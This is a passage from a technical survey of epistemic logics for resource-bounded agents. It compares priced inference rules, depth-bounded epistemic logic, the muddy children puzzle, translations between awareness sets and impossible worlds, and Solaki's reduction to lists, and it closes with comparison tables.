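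Alechina and colleagues propose to repair this by adding reasoning strategies to the logic. A strategy determines which inference an agent makes when several are possible. If Ann knows that Bob prefers the inference to r, she can simulate that inference and will not credit him with q. She also has to know what he overwrites and which premises he has read.

This requirement is realistic for programs, whose designers can publish the strategy, as with the conflict-resolution strategies of rule-based systems, but less so for people. Solaki doubts that we have detailed insight into each other's capacities or the costs of rules, and thinks that we rely on a general impression of what others can work out. Someone relying on such an impression may also underestimate others, as in Parikh's example of a sexist man who underestimates what a woman can infer from something they have both observed.

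An agent's beliefs about her own beliefs raise a similar problem. Alechina and colleagues let an agent who believes α infer that she believes it, but they do not let an agent who doesn't believe α infer that she doesn't. If she made that inference and later derived α, the outdated report that she does not believe α would remain in her memory and contradict her present beliefs. Step logic avoids this by dating such reports.

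### Limits on nesting

A person may also fail to follow what others know because there are too many layers of "she knows that he knows". Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, limit these layers and leave all other reasoning unrestricted. The modal depth d(φ) of a formula is the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another. A sentence about the weather has depth 0, "b knows that it is raining" has depth 1, and "c knows that b knows that it is raining" has depth 2. Each agent has a depth at each world, and

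M, w ⊨ K<sub>a</sub>φ if and only if a's depth at w is at least d(φ), and φ is true at every world that a cannot tell from w

The models contain only possible worlds, so even an agent of depth 0 knows every propositional consequence of what she knows. The formula P<sub>a</sub><sup>n</sup> means that a has a depth of at least n. With it, agents can reason about each other's limits, which they cannot do with the shared bound on nesting in the extension of BMCL. For instance, K<sub>a</sub>(P<sub>b</sub><sup>5</sup> → K<sub>b</sub>p) means that a knows that if b has a depth of at least 5, then b knows p. An agent may also be unsure of her own depth.

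An agent who is deep enough to follow a public announcement of ψ loses d(ψ) of her depth. By the usual reduction axiom, she knows φ after a true announcement of ψ only if she knew beforehand that φ would be true after it, which is written [ψ!]φ. Arthaud and Rinard define the depth of [ψ!]φ as d(ψ) + d(φ), so she needs that much depth before the announcement to know φ after it.

Deciding what happens to agents who cannot follow the announcement is harder. If their depth goes down too, it may fall below zero, and they then know nothing, not even tautologies. Arthaud and Rinard call this amnesia. If the announcement changes only what the deeper agents know and everyone can see the change, there may be knowledge leakage, in which shallow agents learn conclusions that deeper agents drew from a message the shallow agents could not follow.

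Their preferred logic avoids both problems by keeping the original model, with all its worlds, alongside a version in which the announcement has taken place and only the worlds where ψ is true remain. Agents who are too shallow for ψ cannot tell the two versions apart.

The solution makes the logic harder to compute with, because each announcement can double the number of worlds. Model checking is NP-hard and the known algorithm takes exponential time, whereas model checking with ordinary public announcements takes only polynomial time. Arthaud and Rinard give a complete proof system for the logic without announcements, but they prove only soundness for their preferred treatment of announcements.

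### The depth that muddy children need

Arthaud and Rinard apply this logic to a version of the muddy children puzzle in which the children speak in turn. Suppose k children are muddy, and each muddy child except a announces that she does not know whether she is muddy. If a then knows that she is muddy, she must have started with a depth of at least k − 1 and known that she had it. Each of the k − 1 announcements has depth 1 and uses up one unit of her depth. She needs no depth at the end because her conclusion is a plain fact about her forehead.

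They also give a sufficient condition, which includes what the children know about each other. With three muddy children a, b and c, it is

K<sub>a</sub>(P<sub>a</sub><sup>2</sup> ∧ K<sub>b</sub>(P<sub>b</sub><sup>1</sup> ∧ K<sub>c</sub>P<sub>c</sub><sup>0</sup>))

In words, a knows that she has a depth of at least 2 and that b knows that b has a depth of at least 1. The last part is always true, since nobody has a depth below 0. For a hundred muddy children, the necessary depth is 99, which is deeper than any real child can reason.

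The assumption that depth gets used up in this way is less plausible. Suppose a has depth 1 and somebody announces that b does not know whether it is raining. Following this announcement leaves a with depth 0, so a can no longer follow when b announces that she does not know whether she is muddy. Yet someone who can understand one such announcement can normally understand another. The time and effort of reasoning add up from one thought to the next, but a limit on nesting should apply to each thought separately.

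With two muddy children, a needs a depth of only 1, and she needs no special information about b, because b's depth is always at least 0. Solaki's child failed at a puzzle of this size because she ran out of time to apply modus ponens. This logic cannot represent that failure, or the slow child b, who had seen a clean face and heard the father but had not yet combined the two. Since b's inference involves no nesting, the logic has her make it immediately, and a is always right to assume that she has.

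## The same deductions in each framework

Suppose an agent starts with the true sentences p, p → q, q → r, s and s → u, and her only rule is modus ponens. She can derive q from p and then r from q, and she can derive u from s at any point. The preceding frameworks assign different amounts of work to these deductions. The table gives the least she needs to derive each conclusion on its own and all three together, if every application of modus ponens costs 2.

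| What we count | q | r | u | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of priced rules | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Steps, as Bjerring and Skipper count them | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cycles, if she fires every ready rule | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cycles, if she fires one rule at a time | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Inferences that add to a list of accepted sentences | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mental operations that add sets of worlds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
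| Cost to a buyer of information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What the counts assume about parallel work

In Solaki's model, an agent with a capacity of 6 can draw all three conclusions. With a capacity of 5 she can draw only two, either q and r or q and u. If the resource is effort, the total is 6 whether she works on one inference at a time or on several. If the resource is time, adding the costs assumes that she works on one at a time, because deriving q and u simultaneously would take 4 units.

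The number of cycles a timed reasoner needs depends on how many rules she can fire at once. Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and Mark Whitsey analyse two strategies in *A Complete and Decidable Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* (2004). An agent who fires every ready rule infers q and u in one cycle and r in the next, so her total is the length of the longest chain of inferences. If we gave her a hundred more pairs like s and s → u, she would still finish in two cycles, while an agent who fires one rule at a time would need 103. By default, CLIPS fires newly ready rules first, so an agent who fires one rule at a time in this order would infer r immediately after q, and u either first or last.

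Another way to work in parallel is to divide the deductions between two agents. Suppose one has p, p → q and q → r, the other has s and s → u, and each fires one rule per cycle. Together they have all three conclusions after two cycles. But in the systems that Alechina and colleagues describe, copying a sentence from another agent also takes a cycle. Each agent gains at most one sentence per cycle, so neither can have all three conclusions before the third cycle. The second agent therefore saves time only if neither agent needs all three.

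Bjerring and Skipper apply their limit of n steps to each new sentence separately, so two steps are enough for all three conclusions. The agent who fires every ready rule also needs two cycles, but the two counts can differ. If our agent also had q → (u → t), she could derive t in three cycles by inferring q and u together, then u → t, then t. Bjerring and Skipper would count four steps, because the derivation of t uses modus ponens four times.

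An agent with explicit beliefs needs three actions to reach the three conclusions. Actions in these logics have no duration, so we can't tell from the count how long she takes or whether her inferences overlap. In Velázquez Quesada's logic, she adds sentences to a list and has to accept q before she can infer r. In the logic of Balbiani and colleagues, the conditionals belong to her background knowledge, which already includes p → r, so she can infer r from p in one operation without ever forming the belief that q.

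A buyer of information makes deductions without any work, so she knows q, r and u before she asks anything, and it makes no difference whether she deduces them in parallel. Working in parallel can matter for the facts she buys. Suppose that she knows the conditionals but not p or s, and that each question costs 2. She can ask whether p and whether s, and after two positive answers she knows all five remaining facts for a total of 4. If each question instead took 2 units of time at a laboratory, and two laboratories could work simultaneously, she would wait only 2 units.

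### Turning an awareness set into an impossible world

The frameworks also differ in how they represent a conclusion that the agent has not reached, but this difference is often smaller than it looks. In 1990 Wansing proved that we can turn any model with awareness sets into a model with impossible worlds in which the same formulas are valid. The translation has three steps:

1. Keep all the possible worlds as they are.
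2. For each possible world w, add one impossible world that lists exactly the sentences in the awareness set A(w).
3. Let the agent at w consider this new world in addition to the ones she considered before.

A sentence is now true at every world she considers if and only if it is in A(w) and was true at every world she considered before. This is Fagin and Halpern's condition for explicit belief. Implicit belief still depends only on the possible worlds. With several agents, each gets her own impossible world for every w.

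If our agent's awareness set contains just her five premises, the translation adds an impossible world that lists those five sentences. If she then infers q and adds it to her set, translating the new model gives an impossible world that lists q as well. Solaki's model would replace the old impossible world with this same one, so for this agent, adding a sentence to the set and replacing an impossible world are the same change in two notations.

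Wansing gives similar translations for several other logics. These include Fagin and Halpern's logic of local reasoning, which treats an agent as a society of minds, and a logic by Wiebe van der Hoek and John-Jules Meyer in which agents have principles, or prejudices, as well as awareness. Wansing concludes that impossible worlds provide a general framework for epistemic logic. The translations support this as a claim about what the models can represent, but they do not always preserve the original model's explanation of why an agent has those beliefs. For local reasoning, Wansing first determines what the agent explicitly believes in the original model, then lists those sentences at a new impossible world. The list contains the right beliefs but does not show that they came from several minds that may disagree.

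Joseph Halpern pointed out to Wansing that one can often translate in the other direction by discarding the impossible worlds and letting the awareness set at w contain whatever the agent knows at w. Wansing replies that this does not work in general. It can fail, for example, when the only world an agent considers is an impossible one that lists both p and ¬p, so that she knows both. Discarding that world leaves her with none, but Fagin and Halpern require her to consider at least one. Adding a possible world would change what she knows, because no possible world makes both p and ¬p true.

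### When the choice of model affects what an agent can know

Halpern and Pucella work out when this matters. They compare models with awareness sets and models with impossible worlds to two other kinds. One lists what the agent knows at each world. The other represents algorithmic knowledge, on which she knows φ if an algorithm she uses returns "yes" for φ. For any finite set of sentences, all four can represent an agent who knows exactly those sentences, whatever the facts are. With awareness sets, however, Halpern and Pucella do this by letting the agent consider no world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true at all the worlds she considers possible, so her awareness set alone determines what she knows.

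If the agent must consider at least one possible world, her knowledge is consistent, because everything she knows is true at that world. This holds for both awareness sets and impossible worlds, but with this requirement the two differ on knowledge about knowledge. With awareness sets, an agent may know that she knows p without knowing p, if p is in her awareness set at the world she considers but not at the actual world, where the set contains only "I know p". This cannot happen in Halpern and Pucella's impossible-worlds models. Their agent considers the same worlds wherever she is, so if she knows p at one possible world, she knows it at all of them.

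The difference disappears again if she never rules out the actual world, because whatever she knows is then true. Our agent meets this condition, since all her premises are true and she reasons soundly. Propositional logic plus one axiom for knowledge, Kφ → φ, is then complete for both kinds of model.

The two approaches differ even for her once probabilities are added. Suppose she considers the actual world and the impossible world that lists just her five premises, and gives each a probability of ½. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds at which it is true.

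| Sentence | Probability before she infers q | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 |
| p → q | 1 | 1 |
| q | ½ | 1 |
| ¬q | 0 | 0 |

Before the inference, the probabilities of q and ¬q add up to ½. They could add up to more than 1 if she considered an impossible world that listed both. Awareness models give probabilities only to possible worlds, so q would have a probability of 1 from the beginning, because q is true at every possible world where p and p → q are true. Halpern and Pucella regard this as correct for objective probabilities but not for an agent's own estimates, since she may not have noticed that q follows.

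The impossible worlds allow this failure, but they also allow much stranger ones. If the agent need not consider any possible world, the only general restriction on the probability of a single sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1. She may, for example, find p ∧ q more probable than p. A modeller who wants the agent's estimates to be reasonable has to restrict the lists, as with knowledge.

Computational complexity gives no reason to prefer awareness models to impossible-worlds models, or the reverse. Halpern and Pucella prove that deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete for both, with or without probabilities in the language.

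### Choosing between models of equal power

Even where the approaches can represent the same knowledge, a modeller must still say where the lists, algorithms or impossible worlds come from. Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing an approach according to why the agent fails to know something. If she lacks a concept, as William III lacked the concept of nuclear war, awareness sets are natural because we can compute them from the atomic sentences she has. If she lacks computing power and we know her method, algorithmic knowledge is better. They use it to model an adversary who intercepts encrypted messages and can read only those for which he has the key. The algorithm tries to extract a message by splitting what he has intercepted and applying the keys.

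Sometimes the method is unknown or unimportant. Suppose Alice wonders whether Eve has decrypted a message, but does not know or care which algorithm Eve uses. Alice can include the message in Eve's awareness set at some worlds and not at others, and assign a probability to each group of worlds.

Impossible worlds are most natural when the agent is unsure which of several scenarios is real. If Alice does not know whether a large number n is prime, the model should represent her as considering a world where it is prime and a world where it is not. One of these is impossible, but she cannot tell which. An awareness model can describe her with only one world, where n is prime and the sentence "n is prime" is missing from her awareness set. She still does not know that n is prime, but the model does not represent her as considering that it might not be.

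Halpern and Pucella suggest generating the impossible worlds from an incomplete description of the situation. If Alice wants to know which of k numbers are prime and has not tested any of them, the description allows every combination of answers, which gives 2<sup>k</sup> worlds, only one of which is possible. A simple test then removes the worlds that are obviously wrong, such as those where 3 is not prime, but it cannot settle whether 2<sup>24036583</sup> − 1 is prime. She can remove more worlds by putting more resources into the test.

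This is close to the idea of costly inference, and it avoids specifying impossible worlds by hand. But Halpern and Pucella do not define how much computation a better test takes or how many worlds a given amount of computation removes. We need both definitions to model our modus ponens agent, because we already know her method and want to find out how much she can deduce with it.

### Solaki's reduction to lists

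Solaki translates in the opposite direction from Wansing, replacing impossible worlds with lists. The purpose is to prove completeness. Reduction axioms normally eliminate actions by following the truth conditions for the connectives, and impossible worlds do not obey those conditions. Solaki therefore adds operators that describe the impossible worlds from outside:

- L<sub>K</sub>φ: φ is true at every possible world.
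- I<sub>K</sub>φ: φ is true at every impossible world.
- Î<sub>K</sub>φ: φ is true at some impossible world.
- ⟨RAD⟩<sub>ρ</sub>φ: φ is true at some world in the ρ-radius of the current world, the set of worlds that replace it when the agent applies ρ.
- [RAD]<sub>ρ</sub>φ: φ is true at every world in that radius.

Revisable knowledge has its own versions of the first three operators, which consider only worlds at least as plausible as the current one.

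The reduced model contains only the possible worlds. For K, Solaki gives each of them two lists, one of the formulas that were true at every impossible world and one of those true at some impossible world. I<sub>K</sub>φ now means that φ is on the first list, and Î<sub>K</sub>φ that it is on the second. By the reduction theorem, every formula that does not mention applying a rule is true at a possible world of the original model if and only if it is true at the same world of the reduced one.

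To apply this to our agent, we need an original model with an impossible world for every stage of reasoning she could reach. These six worlds all list the five premises, and they add either no conclusions, q, u, q and r, q and u, or q, r and u. Among propositional sentences, the reduced model's "every" list therefore contains only the premises, and its "some" list contains the premises plus q, r and u.

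Knowledge now satisfies the equivalence

Kφ ↔ (L<sub>K</sub>φ ∧ I<sub>K</sub>φ)

This has the same form as Fagin and Halpern's clause for explicit belief, with the "every" list as the awareness set. Although q is true at every possible world, our agent does not know q, because q is missing from that list.

The most informative reduction axiom describes what an inference does to the impossible worlds:

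⟨ρ⟩I<sub>K</sub>φ ↔ (cp ≥ c<sub>ρ</sub> ∧ Aρ ∧ I<sub>K</sub>[RAD]<sub>ρ</sub>φ)

The left side of the axiom is true when φ is true at every impossible world after the agent applies ρ. The right side is true when she has enough capacity, the rule is available to her, and φ is true at every world that would replace one of the present impossible worlds. Let ρ be the rule that infers q from p and p → q, and let φ be q. Of the six impossible worlds, only the one that lists just the premises and the one that adds u lack q. A world that lists q would replace each of them. The other four already list q and stay as they are. The right side is therefore true as long as the agent has the rule and at least 2 units of capacity. If ρ exposed a contradiction at some impossible world, nothing would replace that world, and the axiom would place no condition on it.

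The corresponding axiom for possible worlds needs a condition that Solaki does not state. It is

⟨ρ⟩L<sub>K</sub>φ ↔ (cp ≥ c<sub>ρ</sub> ∧ Aρ ∧ L<sub>K</sub>⟨ρ⟩φ)

Suppose the agent has ρ available at the actual world but not at some other possible world, and q is true at every possible world. After she applies ρ at the actual world, q is still true at every possible world, so the left side is true for q. But ⟨ρ⟩q is false at the other world because she lacks ρ there, so the right side is false. Solaki's definition of a model allows this case. Requiring the agent to have the same rules at every possible world, with a matching axiom, would exclude it. The muddy children example already satisfies that requirement.

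The reduction keeps the costs and the capacity, so our agent still needs 6 units for her three conclusions, but it loses the reason for her ignorance. She does not know q in the original model because she still considers a scenario without it, whereas in the reduced model q is merely absent from a list. The lists also do not record which sentences occur together. Both q and u are on the "some" list, but we cannot tell from this whether any one scenario contains both.

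We also can't read the lists as what the agent has accepted or is aware of. For the axiom above to work, the "every" list has to contain formulas like [RAD]<sub>ρ</sub>q, which describe how one impossible world would be replaced by another. The reduced model contains neither of those worlds, and the agent may never have thought about them. Solaki acknowledges that the parts of the reduced model lack the intuitive readings of the original, and uses the reduced model only as a technical device.

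No translation that leaves formulas unchanged, as Wansing's does, could connect priced rules with bought information, because (Kp ∧ K(p → q)) → Kq is valid for the buyer in the logic of Dolgorukov and colleagues but not for Solaki's agent. In the table below, "bounded teams" are Alechina and colleagues' agents with limited memory and communication, "accepted sentences" refers to Velázquez Quesada's logic, and "working memory" refers to the logic of Balbiani and colleagues. The results for timed reasoning include the general theorems in *Modelling communicating agents in timed reasoning logics*, which also studies two communicating agents with different strategies for choosing rules.

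| Framework | What uses up resources | What halts reasoning | Closure under consequence | Outside information | Agents | Completeness and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priced rules | Each application of a rule | Too little of any one resource | None | Free or effortful announcements, and upgrades | One in the 2022 model, several in later work | Complete for inferences, given the same rules at every possible world; the 2022 paper states no complexity result |
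| Timed reasoning | Each cycle takes time, but the supply has no limit | Having no rule left to fire | None at a given cycle | Dated observations | One or several | Complete; belief at a given cycle is decidable |
| Bounded teams | Cycles, memory and copying | Limits on memory and copying can put a conclusion out of reach | None | Stored premises and copies from other agents | Several | Complete for single formulas; a model checker finds the bounds for particular problems |
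| Accepted sentences | Nothing | Having no rule whose premises she has accepted | Full for implicit knowledge, none for explicit knowledge | Observations that delete worlds and add a sentence | One | Complete |
| Working memory | Nothing | Lacking the conditional in background knowledge | Full for background knowledge; explicit beliefs are closed only under known equivalence | Perception | One or several | Complete and decidable; without mental operations, satisfiability is NP-complete for one agent and PSPACE-complete for several |
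| Bought information | Each question | Nothing, though a small budget limits questions | Full | Correct answers to paid queries | Several, alone or in groups | Complete for single formulas; model checking takes polynomial time; satisfiability is EXPTIME-hard and in NEXPTIME |
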